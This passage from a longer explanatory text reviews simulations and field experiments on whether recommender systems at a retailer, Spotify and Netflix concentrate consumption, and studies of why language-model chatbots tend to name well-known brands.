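They began with a version of the urn model with two products, A and B. Without recommendations, each customer buys A with probability $p$. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more to similar customers so far, and the customer accepts the suggestion with probability $r$. The chance that the next customer buys A is therefore

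$$P(A) = \begin{cases} p(1-r) + r & \text{if A is ahead} \\ p(1-r) & \text{if B is ahead} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a recommender suggests whichever of two products, A and B, has sold more. If 70% of customers would choose A unaided and half follow the recommendation, the chance that the next customer buys A is 85% while A is ahead and 35% while B is ahead, so either product can keep its lead. A ends up with 85% of sales in 73% of cases. In the other 27%, B takes an early lead by chance and ends up with 65% of sales, although most customers would have preferred A.

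Weaker recommendations allow the kind of self-correction that van de Rijt described. If 90% of customers prefer A and a quarter accept the recommendation, each customer has a 67.5% chance of choosing A even while B is ahead, so A always regains the lead. The winner is then predictable, but the recommender still makes the market slightly more concentrated, because A's share settles at about 93% instead of 90%.

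For a more realistic test, Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 consumers and 50 products as points on a map. Consumers preferred products close to them, but could buy only products they knew about. At first they knew mostly the mainstream products at the centre of the map, plus a few close to them. A recommendation made a consumer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. Each run had 200 rounds without recommendations and 200 with them, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

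| What consumers saw | Gini of sales | Different items bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Plain collaborative filter | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Collaborative filter that marks down popular items | 0.74 | 1.83 |
| List of the top five sellers | 0.85 | not given |

Only the filter that marked down popular items produced the well-known combination in which each person bought a wider range of products but total sales became slightly more concentrated. This happened because the filter tended to lead people to the same new products. The plain filter narrowed both the range each person bought and the spread of total sales. It still raised the average number of products people were aware of from 5.98 to 6.33, which may be why users feel that recommenders help them discover things even when they end up buying a narrower range.

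The effect in the last row of the table again depends on the baseline. Both filters made sales more concentrated than no recommendations did, but less concentrated than a bestseller list did. A shop that replaces its bestseller list with a personalised recommender could therefore spread its sales more widely.

The results also depend on how strongly recommendations influence consumers. When a recommendation only told consumers that a product existed, without making them more likely to pick it, the plain filter raised the Gini by 1.4% and the other filter lowered it by 1.4%. In this case, consumers also found products that suited them better. When recommendations strongly influenced their choices, consumers often bought a product that suited them less well because it was recommended.

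### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

In February 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues published a simulation with consumers based on real records, whereas Fleder and Hosanagar had used invented ones. After filtering, the data covered 1,021 Amazon shoppers with 1,448 items, and 366 Last.fm listeners with 9,254 artists. Of the eight recommenders they tested, six were collaborative filters and two also used information about the users and items.

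Each recommender first learned from several months of real data. The simulation then ran for two years, with each simulated user making as many choices per day as the real person had. The adoption rate set how often users picked from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing for themselves. The researchers tried rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%. They retrained the recommender after each month, and in the second year they used only the original data and the most recent twelve months of simulated choices.

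The rise in the collective Gini on Amazon from 0.71 to 0.95, mentioned earlier, came from a recommender called SpectralCF, which looks for broad patterns in the network of users and items. Purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36% higher at 80% adoption than at 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. The average overlap between two shoppers' purchase histories also more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption.

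In an extreme case, SpectralCF recommended only about 25 of the Amazon items (1.7%) when Barlacchi and colleagues tested the recommenders before the simulation began, which made it close to a bestseller list. The three recommenders with the steepest rise in concentration also had the lowest coverage. One of them used item information, so using such information does not prevent the problem. Accuracy did not require concentration either, since the most accurate recommender on Amazon covered 71% of the items.

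The "items" on Amazon also appear to be product categories, such as coffee, rather than individual products, so the simulation does not show whether a leading coffee brand would increase its lead over smaller rivals.

The effects were mild on Last.fm. The overlap between listeners rose by at most 15%, and the most popular artists gained hardly any new listeners, though existing fans played them more. ItemKNN, one of the simplest methods, recommends items that the same people tend to choose together, and it brought new listeners to niche artists. Last.fm's catalogue is much larger relative to its number of users than Amazon's, and people's histories overlap less, which may be why the same recommenders had such different effects.

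### Narrowing without any recommendations

Individual diversity fell over time even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused that decline. The most likely explanation is how the simulated users choose for themselves.

Barlacchi and colleagues drew 40% of each user's options from the items most popular overall, 40% from that user's past favourites and 20% from items new to the user. An item's appeal rose with its popularity, apart from a small bonus for rare items, and popularity counted for more with users whose consumption was already concentrated. The researchers updated the options every month using the latest choices. Even without a recommendation algorithm, these rules create a feedback loop in which users are repeatedly offered their past favourites and popular items.

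The measure may add to the effect, because the individual Gini covers only items a person has already chosen. Someone who has just started listening may have played ten bands once each, which gives a Gini of 0. After a year, they will have played some bands far more than others, so their Gini will have risen even if their tastes never changed.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is largely an illusion created by comparing adoption rates at a single point in time. But if diversity also falls without recommendations, its fall over time does not show the effect of recommendations. Comparing adoption rates is a better way to measure that effect, because it holds the users and the length of the simulation constant. Listening on Last.fm is therefore more even than it would be with lower adoption, though not more even than it was at the start.

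### Recommenders built like language models

Some newer recommenders use the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A generative recommender gives each item a short code made of parts called tokens. Similar items often share the first few tokens. The recommender generates the next item's code one token at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence.

Generative recommenders still favour popular items. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them and found that the most popular 20% of items filled more than 97% of the recommendation lists. One was up to 45 times better at predicting a user's next choice when that choice was a popular item. Increasing that system's size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters did not solve the problem.

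Yin and colleagues trace the bias to training. Each training example makes the correct token more likely and all the others less likely. Tokens that belong mainly to rare items are seldom correct, so training mostly lowers their probability. The disadvantage multiplies with each token the system writes in an item's code. If the system overrates the popular option by a factor of 1.5 at each of three tokens, it overrates the popular item by 1.5³, or about 3.4, overall. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) measured this kind of amplification and found that it averaged 246% per step for the most popular group of tokens and was stronger for later tokens.

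This explanation is incomplete, because the downward pushes weaken as a token's predicted probability falls. A flexible enough model, trained for long enough, would settle at the frequencies in the data. The predicted probabilities of rare tokens fall below those frequencies only if there is another cause, such as a model that is too limited or training that stops too soon.

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, analyse a different part of the transformer, called attention. Attention determines how much weight the model gives to each item in a user's history when it predicts the next one. The model gives each past item a relevance score $z$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If items A and B appear $n_A$ and $n_B$ times in the history, the ratio of their total weights is

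$$\frac{\text{weight of A}}{\text{weight of B}} = \frac{n_A}{n_B} \times e^{\,z_A - z_B}$$

If A appears six times and B four times, and their scores are equal, A gets 1.5 times as much weight as B, which matches their frequencies. The ratio rises to 2.5 if A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, and to 4.1 if it is 1 higher. Small differences in score become large differences in weight because the formula is exponential.

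A more frequent item can gain a higher score because it appears in more training examples, so its numbers move faster early in training. Han and colleagues define amplification as the ratio of the weights divided by the ratio of the frequencies. In the simplest case, when the current situation is equally similar to those in which users typically choose A and B, they prove that average amplification is at least

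$$e^{\,c\,(f_A - f_B) - \varepsilon}$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the items' frequencies as shares of the data. The constant $c$ grows with the length of training, the size of each training step and the similarity to those typical situations. The term $\varepsilon$ allows for the effects of later training. If $\varepsilon$ is small, A gets more weight than its frequency alone would give it.

The proof covers a very simplified model with a single attention unit, whereas real transformers have many, along with other parts that could weaken or strengthen the effect. Training directly rewards this unit for giving weight to the correct item, as a stand-in for the usual goal of predicting the next choice. All items start out equal, and the training examples are independent. Most importantly, the result depends heavily on Han and colleagues' assumption that later training does not cancel the early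 advantage. They argue that this is plausible because developers often stop training when the average error no longer improves much, and rare items contribute little to that average. The proof shows how attention could magnify popularity, but it does not measure the size of the effect in any working recommender.

They also prove that retraining on choices the AI made for people makes recommendations more concentrated over time. The effect can be small if people keep making some choices themselves. With ten equally popular options, and 100 choices by people and 100 by the AI in each round, their formula gives a rise in the HHI (on the scale to 1) from 0.100 to about 0.112, where it levels off. But the AI in this model picks each option in proportion to its estimated popularity. A system that always picked the top option would narrow the choice much faster.

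### What simulated users leave out

None of these models can show how often real people follow recommendations. Fleder and Hosanagar set that rate themselves, as do Barlacchi and colleagues, and it largely determines the results. Someone who opens a music app to hear a particular album follows recommendations far less often than someone who lets it play whatever comes next.

Real people may also want variety. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave their simulated consumers a strong desire for it, the filter that gave popular items less weight lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.03 instead of raising it. Their simulation also kept the range of products and people's tastes fixed. In reality, musicians release new songs, shops change their stock, friends make suggestions, and people can develop new tastes from what a recommender shows them.

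Using real records does not fully solve this problem. The Amazon purchases date from 2018 to 2020, when Amazon was already recommending products, so a simulation that starts from them has no clean record of what people would have bought with different recommendations or none. To find out, researchers have to vary the recommendations that real users see.

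## What experiments on live platforms found

Three large experiments have varied the recommendations shown to real users, at a Canadian online shop, on Spotify and on Netflix. Adding recommendations made sales at the shop more concentrated, while better recommendations made listening on Spotify and viewing on Netflix less concentrated. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because each experiment compared recommendations with a different baseline.

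### A shop with and without recommendations

In August 2013, one of North America's five largest retailers tested recommendations on its Canadian website for two weeks. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed the results, which covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Roughly a tenth of visitors, chosen at random, saw a panel on each product page of items that other viewers of the product had also viewed. Another tenth saw a panel based on what people had bought, and everyone else saw no panel. Both panels used a standard form of collaborative filtering and usually showed six items.

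Both panels made views and purchases more concentrated, and the purchase-based panel had the larger effect. Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration mostly across narrow product categories, such as speakers or desktop computers. The top category had 2.2% of purchases among people who saw no panel and 5.6% among those who saw the purchase-based one. The top five categories' share rose from 10.0% to 14.5%.

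The effect varied by department. With the purchase-based panel, the Gini coefficient of purchases rose from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pets and from 0.71 to 0.81 in toys, but stayed at 0.74 in clothing. Concentration rose by a statistically significant amount in seven of the 16 departments and fell significantly in none. When Lee and Hosanagar repeated the analysis with individual products, concentration rose significantly in all 16.

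People did explore, but their new purchases tended to overlap because similar shoppers got similar suggestions. The best-connected categories shared buyers with more other categories when shoppers saw recommendations. The top category shared buyers with 43 others in the control group and 61 with the purchase-based panel. Film buyers who saw that panel combined more genres, but comedy's share of their purchases was 11 percentage points higher than the share of action, the top genre in the control group.

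The variety of each person's purchases did not change consistently. It rose for films, but a general change would have been very hard to detect because only 16,774 users bought anything and most of them bought a single item.

Niche categories sold more with recommendations but lost market share. Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel bought 5% more items on average. The less popular half of the categories sold more per user with either panel than without, but popular categories gained more. For example, if a small producer's sales rise from 100 to 102 while total sales rise from 10,000 to 10,500, its share falls from 1% to 0.97%. Lee and Hosanagar point out that the extra sales can lower the producer's costs per unit, but the lost share can leave it less well known than its rivals.

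### Personal or popular podcasts

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of a "Podcasts to Try" shelf on Spotify's home screen. The test ran for two weeks in spring 2019 with 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had played or followed a podcast on Spotify before. About half saw ten podcasts that a neural network had picked using their music history and demographic details. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their age group, gender and country.

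Personalised recommendations led to 28.90% more podcast streams per user than a shelf of popular podcasts. The entire increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. About 6.5% of users shown personalised recommendations played a podcast, compared with about 4.8% of those shown popular ones. Users shown personalised recommendations also played more podcasts that they had found elsewhere in the app, but this increase was much smaller.

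Holtz and colleagues measured aggregate diversity by how far each listener's mix of categories, such as comedy or true crime, was from the average mix. For $n$ listeners, where $\Gamma_j$ is listener $j$'s mix and $\bar{\Gamma}$ is the average,

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[1-\cos(\Gamma_j,\bar{\Gamma})\right]^2$$

The cosine is 1 when a listener's mix has the same proportions as the average, and 0 when the two have no category in common. Personalisation raised $D$, which measures how much listeners differ from each other, by 5.96%, from 0.710 to 0.753. It also spread attention more evenly across podcasts. For the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts in each group, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

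Listeners' individual mixes of categories became 11.51% less varied on average. Holtz and colleagues measured variety using entropy, which is 0 if all of a person's listening is in one category and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two. Average entropy among people who played a podcast fell from 0.62 to 0.55. Because the recommendations also changed who played podcasts, the researchers made a separate estimate for people who would have listened whichever shelf they saw, and found a similar fall of 11.29%.

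This is weaker evidence of narrowing than it seems. People who played podcasts averaged only about one and a half streams each, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among the podcast's category tags. Someone who played one podcast tagged "Comedy" and "Stories" therefore scores 0.69 for diversity, while someone who played one tagged only "Comedy" scores 0. Some of the fall in diversity could be because the personalised podcasts had fewer tags, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much. The shelf also disappeared once a user played or followed any podcast, so the experiment mainly measured people's first choices.

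The differences between the groups shrank quickly once the test ended. But Spotify then removed the shelf for a while and gave everyone the personalised version in late May, so the later data cannot show whether a longer period of personalised recommendations would have changed people's habits.

### Two months of improvements at Netflix

In a test from February to April 2025, Netflix kept one group of subscribers on the starting version of a recommender and gave another group each improvement as engineers released it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 days of data on 8,559,252 subscribers in the two groups.

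Engineers made routine improvements to how they built and trained the models, how much weight they gave to actions such as playing or rating a title, and which information the models used. They also added specialised models for particular parts of the app. No change was meant to promote titles of a particular level of popularity.

Aridor and colleagues sorted titles by how often people played them during the test. They called the top 5% superstars, the next 45% the middle-tail and the bottom half the long-tail. The improved recommender showed fewer superstars and more middle-tail titles, and people's viewing shifted the same way. The most popular 1% lost the most, while the long-tail's share hardly changed.

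The HHI fell by 5.7% for recommendations but by only 1.2% for plays. Some gap is to be expected, because subscribers can search for a title, continue a series or ignore the recommendations.

A superstar in this experiment is not necessarily an incumbent. Netflix constantly adds and removes titles, so the researchers could not sort them by their popularity before the test. A series that became an instant hit on its release in March 2025 would count as a superstar. The result therefore shows attention moving away from the most popular titles at the time, which may or may not have had a long-standing lead.

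Viewing hours also rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%. Subscribers watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. However, both fell slightly as a share of all the titles people played.

The likely reason is that the recommender persuaded people to try extra titles, and people tend to like their later choices less than their first ones. When Aridor and colleagues tried to allow for this, they could not tell whether the new choices were better or worse than the ones they replaced. People found more to watch, but there is no clear evidence that they enjoyed the average title more.

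### Why better inference needs popularity less

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a simple model. A title's value to a viewer is its general appeal plus that viewer's particular taste for it. The recommender knows the general appeal but has only a noisy signal of the particular taste, so it estimates the value of title $j$ to viewer $i$ as

$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}{1+\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}$$

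Here $\mu_j$ is the title's general appeal and $\eta_{ij}$ is the signal of the viewer's taste. The weight $w_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of data on the title ($\lambda_j$), the quality of the technology ($\delta$) and how much tastes vary ($\sigma^2$).

When the technology is poor, the weights are close to 0 and the recommender shows nearly everyone the title with the greatest general appeal. The same kind of shrinkage kept the newcomer below the incumbent in the earlier example with 20 added likes and dislikes. Better technology learns more about people's tastes from the same data, so it can rely less on general appeal.

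Suppose a hit has a general appeal of 1, a middle-tail title 0.5 and a long-tail title 0, and there is ten times as much data on the middle-tail title as on the long-tail one. One viewer has a particular taste of 1.2 for the middle-tail title, which makes its true value to her 1.7. Another has a particular taste of 2 for the long-tail title, so its true value to him is 2. Neither has any special feeling about the hit. If the signals happen to be accurate, and with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$ for the middle-tail title, the recommender's estimates are:

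| Quality of technology ($\delta$) | Hit | Middle-tail title, first viewer | Long-tail title, second viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.33 |

Doubling quality from 0.5 to 1 is enough for the first viewer to get the right recommendation. The second viewer keeps getting the hit until quality passes 10, even though he would gain more from the right match. Long-tail titles also have few such fans, so finding one adds little to total viewing.

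The middle-tail therefore gains most only at a certain stage of the technology. Early improvements to a recommender mostly help match people with the hits they prefer. Later ones help middle-tail titles most, until the recommender has found most of their fans. Further improvements then help the long-tail. Aridor and colleagues believe that Netflix is in the middle stage, but they illustrate the stages with hypothetical curves and do not estimate where Netflix stands.

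The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't really test it, because the main version of the model assumes that the middle-tail gains most from better technology. The model also holds the amount of data on each title constant, so it leaves out the feedback loop.

Aridor and colleagues expect similar results where tastes differ, the catalogue is large and people pay nothing extra for each item. The platform also needs enough data on its moderately popular items. A small shop may not have that, and its moderately popular items would then be in the same position as Netflix's long-tail items.

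### Going back to older methods

Sixty days of updates cannot show how much recommenders have changed over a decade. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated this with a model of viewers' choices, which they fitted to data on about two million American subscribers and 7,000 titles. Netflix's recommendations include some random variation. This helped the researchers separate how much people wanted to watch a title from the boost it got from being recommended. They then simulated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender:

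| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. A popularity list and matrix factorisation, the type of method Netflix used about ten years earlier, would each make viewing much more concentrated as measured by the HHI, but would barely change the Gini coefficient.

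The two measures can diverge like this when most titles have very few viewers. For example, a catalogue might have 1,000 titles, of which 100 have 1% of the viewing each and the rest have none. If ten of those 100 rise to 3% each and the other 90 fall to about 0.78%, the HHI rises from 100 to 144, but the Gini rises only from 0.90 to 0.92. The HHI is very sensitive to changes at the top, whereas the 900 unwatched titles keep the Gini high in both cases.

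Zielnicki and colleagues checked their model against a separate five-week experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of titles more often and others less. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. Replacing the entire recommender is a far bigger change, though, so the simulated figures are less certain than this correlation suggests.

The simulation also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, not the system Netflix once ran, so it may exaggerate how concentrated viewing used to be. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), an article from Northwestern University's business school, Aridor said only that recommenders from ten years ago may have led people to cluster around the same titles.

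Replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would lower the concentration of viewing, as measured by the HHI, by only 2.5%, which suggests that today's recommender adds little to it. But the viewers in the model formed their tastes and habits while using Netflix's recommendations, so this baseline, like a chronological feed, may already include some of the recommender's effect.

### How the results can all be true

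| | Retailer, 2013 | Spotify, 2019 | Netflix, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Recommendations or none | Personal or popular picks | Updated or frozen recommender |
| Algorithm | Standard collaborative filter | Neural network using music history | Mature system combining several models |
| Product | Goods with individual prices | Podcasts, for people new to them | Films and series for a flat fee |
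| Main level of measurement | Narrow product categories | Podcast categories | Titles |
| Duration | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 60 days |
| Overall concentration | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Variety per person | No consistent change | Fewer categories | More titles |

Different baselines probably explain most of the difference between the retailer's and Spotify's results. The retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Spotify compared them with something close to a bestseller list. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation also gave opposite results for those two comparisons. Spotify's result does not show that listening was more spread out than it would have been with no shelf.

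Netflix's experiment has a similar limit. Improving the recommender made viewing less concentrated, but the frozen version was already advanced, and no group went without recommendations. The retailer used a much older kind of algorithm, and the simulated return to matrix factorisation suggests that older methods concentrate attention more. These results are consistent with recommenders narrowing choice less than they once did, but they do not establish that trend, because the platforms and products also differed between experiments.

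Holtz and colleagues suggest that part of their disagreement with Lee and Hosanagar comes from measuring different things. This cannot be the main reason their results on overall concentration differ, since both studies used the Gini coefficient, which rose at the retailer and fell on Spotify. The choice of measure matters more for the variety in what each person chose. Someone who watches three crime series instead of two has watched more titles but no more genres. A rise in titles per person, like Netflix's 1.2%, and a fall in category variety, like Spotify's, could therefore occur on the same platform.

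The type of product may also matter, though none of the three experiments varied it. Toaster buyers may have more reason than podcast listeners to stick to what others have chosen, because they risk money rather than a few minutes.

### Short tests and shared data

The longest of these tests lasted 60 days, which is short for a process that may build up over years. In the two-year simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, Amazon shoppers who widened their purchases mostly converged on items that were already popular.

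The feedback loop also had little chance to operate in these experiments, because neither recommender was trained mainly on choices it had influenced. Spotify did not update its recommendations during the test. The retailer retrained its algorithms every three days, but on data from the whole website, where 77% of the users in the experiment saw no recommendations.

Even a longer test would have this problem if the groups shared their data, because each algorithm would learn partly from the choices of people who use the other one. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, and found evidence of it in a large test on a live, worldwide recommender. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains that an ordinary test with shared data does not measure what would happen if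 everyone used one algorithm rather than the other, which is what a company wants to know.

At Netflix, most subscribers had the updated recommender. If the frozen version kept learning from new viewing data, most of that data came from subscribers with the updated one, which may have reduced the difference between the two groups. Training each algorithm only on its own group's data would avoid this bias, but Brennan and colleagues note that each would then have less data to learn from.

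### Company authors and curated catalogues

The Netflix experiment's authors all worked for Netflix during the project. Four of the Spotify study's six authors worked for Spotify, and Holtz was an intern there while analysing the data. Random assignment makes it harder for an employer's interests to distort a result, but it does not stop a company from choosing which results to publish. Netflix runs holdback tests periodically, and a finding that its recommender both increases viewing and spreads it more widely is good publicity. The Netflix paper also reports unflattering results, including a lower share of thumbs-up ratings and no real gain for the long tail.

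Netflix also chooses what goes into its catalogue, so even its long tail consists of films and series that the company thought worth licensing or making. These figures leave out any film it turned down, even one that many subscribers would have enjoyed. A site where anyone can upload a video has many more items with almost no data, and Aridor and colleagues' model predicts that a recommender will serve those items worst.

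## Why language models name well-known brands

The recommenders at the Canadian shop, Spotify and Netflix learned from records of what people had chosen. A chatbot that answers without searching has no such record and relies on what it learned from its training text. Well-known brands appear in far more of that text, so the chatbot is more likely to name them.

### From training text to brand names

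Suppose 60% of the training sentences beginning "the best running shoes are made by" continue with one brand, and 1% with another. Because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word, a well-trained model will give the two names probabilities of about 60% and 1%. Preference tuning later changes these probabilities, but it is very unlikely to make the model name a brand it never learned. Short lists widen the gap, because a brand only slightly less likely than the fourth name may rarely appear in a list of four.

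Outsiders can rarely test this explanation, because most companies keep their training data secret. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of that data. They then gave two OLMo models pairs of these names, asked which was more popular, and turned the answers into rankings.

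The larger model's rankings correlated with the counts at 0.80 on average, and the smaller model's at 0.74. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. The counts also correlated with Wikipedia page views at 0.76, so names that are common in the training text tend to be ones that people look up.

These figures overstate the link because Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 most common and 200 rarest names of each type from a larger sample, and it is easy to tell a famous city from a hamlet. The larger model's correlation with the counts was 0.51 among the common names alone and 0.31 among the rare ones. They conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than real-world popularity, but they do not report how closely those judgements followed page views. Their best evidence comes from the rare names, where page views barely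 correlated with the counts (0.10) but the models' rankings still did somewhat.

A model could also rank brands by fame without recommending the famous ones, so researchers have to look at the recommendations themselves.

### How often popular brands appear

In October 2026, Monaco and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 shopping questions in Italian. The questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, came from real Google searches about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, and none named a brand. Each model answered every question ten times with web search available and ten times without it. The researchers ran this full set once with no information about the buyer and once with each of three short buyer descriptions, for 19,200 answers in total.

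The researchers tracked 1,176 brands. Those in the least popular fifth appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, and those in the most popular fifth in 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the model. Even the higher rates are low because each sector has hundreds of brands and most questions are unrelated to any particular one. With search available, the models named and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

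More popular brands got more mentions in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, sector and search setting. Citations of brands' own websites showed the pattern clearly in only eight of 12 combinations.

Describing the buyer slightly weakened the link between how often people search for a brand and how often models name it. Without a description, a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.98 more answers out of 100. With a description, the difference fell to between 0.80 and 0.89, a statistically significant drop for two of the three descriptions. A stated budget or level of experience probably gives the model something to match brands to, so it relies less on the best-known names.

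*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap. The researchers sorted 533 brands in 19 sectors into five tiers, from category leaders such as Salesforce to regional firms such as the payroll company BrightPay. They put 215 commercial questions to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at low and high reasoning effort, in about 37,000 runs. In the table, a brand "surfaced" if it appeared in a model's search queries, the search results or the model's answer.

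| Tier | Surfaced per relevant question (Claude, high effort) | Surfaced in at least one run | Recommended once surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 77% | 100% | 25–41% |
| Established challengers | 60% | 100% | 37–52% |
| Mid-market brands | 23% | 88% | 34–40% |
| Specialists | 8% | 52% | 25–36% |
| Regional firms | 3% | 48% | 13–26% |

About half of the specialists and regional firms never came up. But the specialists that did come up were recommended nearly as often as the leaders, and challengers did better than leaders with both models at both levels of effort. Being well known therefore seems to matter most for being considered at all. Selection may explain some of the specialists' success, since an obscure brand tends to come up only for questions that suit it particularly well.

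Longer conversations did not help the obscure brands. Jack and colleagues had another AI model play a buyer and ask follow-up questions, and it mostly asked about brands from the first answer.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers built the test. They took the top tiers from industry lists such as Gartner's Magic Quadrant, and a model that searches the web may read the same lists. They also treated every question in a brand's sector as relevant to that brand, so a British payroll company would count as missing from an answer about payroll in Texas. All four authors work at Unusual, a marketing firm, which gives them a commercial interest in showing that brands need help with AI.

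### Why web search does not close the gap

In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, web search made almost no difference on average to the advantage of popular brands, although it could in principle fill gaps in a model's memory. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without web search, and in 0.89 more with it.

One reason is that the model writes the search queries, and it is more likely to include brands it already associates with the topic. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied 651 questions about home internet in the United States. They first asked GPT-5.4 nano, without search, which brands it would recommend. When they turned search on, the model put a brand into its queries in 67% of cases if it had named that brand from memory, and in 11% of cases if it had not. Monaco and colleagues found a similar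 pattern in GPT-5.5. Among the travel brands it mentioned, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were in its first search, before it had seen any results, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth. The difference was smaller for insurance brands, at 8% and 1%.

It is harder to say how many names come purely from memory. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of the brands that ChatGPT's model brought up itself did not appear on any page it cited. But the model consulted about 26 pages per question and cited about three, so it may have read some of those names on the other pages. Monaco and colleagues checked all the pages the search returned and found that 95.5% of the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned appeared on at least one of them. Those names could still have come from memory, because a model that searches for a brand it remembers will naturally find pages about it.

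The overall average also combines markets where search had different effects. With GPT-5.5, search roughly doubled the advantage of popular insurers but reduced that of popular travel brands. The comparison was a weak test for Gemini because it searched in fewer than half of the calls where it could. When it did search, popularity made less difference (0.95 more answers out of 100, against 1.34 without search). But Gemini chose when to search, so the questions it searched on may have been different in kind from the rest.

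Search can matter a great deal to companies that the model has little information about. Chen and Koudas also studied small vendors of software for architecture and engineering firms. ChatGPT's model rarely put these vendors' names into its queries and took them from the first results instead. When it cited an independent page that named a vendor, the odds that it named that vendor were about 40 times as high as when it didn't, compared with about four times for the big internet providers. A small company may therefore gain more than a famous one from coverage on other people's websites.

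### The same page under a different name

Popular brands may sell better products, so the audit can't show whether a name matters in itself. Monaco and colleagues tested this with an experiment in which the product description stayed the same. For each of 24 questions, they took five real product pages and chose one that the models had ranked near the middle. They then changed only the names on that page, including its web address, and asked four models to rank all five pages without searching the web. The models were the three from the audit and DeepSeek-V3.2. Every page appeared equally often in each position. This produced 38,400 rankings, and the average rank of the altered page was:

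| Names on the page | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| True brand, true product name | 3.21 |
| True brand, invented product name | 3.35 |
| Better-known real brand, invented product name | 3.41 |
| Less-known real brand, invented product name | 3.46 |
| Invented brand, invented product name | 3.65 |

The page ranked 0.44 positions higher with its real names than with invented ones. The effect appeared with all four models and in all four sectors, and ranged from 0.24 positions with DeepSeek to 0.57 with GPT-5.5.

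The middle rows separate the effect of familiarity from that of popularity. The better-known brands typically had about 240 times as many Google searches as the less-known ones but ranked only 0.05 positions higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The less-known brands still ranked 0.19 positions above the invented ones. In a further 9,600 rankings, the better-known and less-known brands appeared with their own real products and ranked almost equally, at 0.27 and 0.29 positions above the invented brand.

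Popularity and familiarity therefore seem to be different advantages. When a model answers from memory, the more often a brand appears in the training text, the more likely the model is to name it. When the model has the pages in front of it, it doesn't need to recall brands, and the main difference is between names it has learned and names it has not. This resembles the two-stage account of the Music Lab, in which download counts had more influence on which songs people tried than on which ones they kept. A small but established shoemaker may rarely come up when a model answers from memory, yet do well whenever a model reads its page. A shoemaker founded after the model's training is at a disadvantage in both cases, because the model can't recall its name and hasn't learned to recognise it on a page.

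The evidence that extra fame adds nothing is weaker than the evidence for familiarity. The uncertainty range around the 0.05 estimate runs from −0.11 to +0.22, so extra fame could still have half as large an effect as the true names. All the less-known brands had come up in the earlier audit, so none was completely obscure. An invented brand is also a rough stand-in for a real start-up, which might have reviews and press coverage that a search would find.

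A familiar name can also count against a product. Chen and Koudas gave descriptions of five products to ChatGPT's model, with or without the brand names, and asked for its top three. Adding the names raised the chance of making the top three by 12 percentage points for Google Fiber and by 16 for Loopio, a niche software vendor, but lowered it by 33 for Spectrum, a cable company. Many of the questions were about fibre internet, so the model was apparently using what it had already learned about Spectrum, since the descriptions gave the same facts with and without the names.

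### How little it takes to outweigh a name

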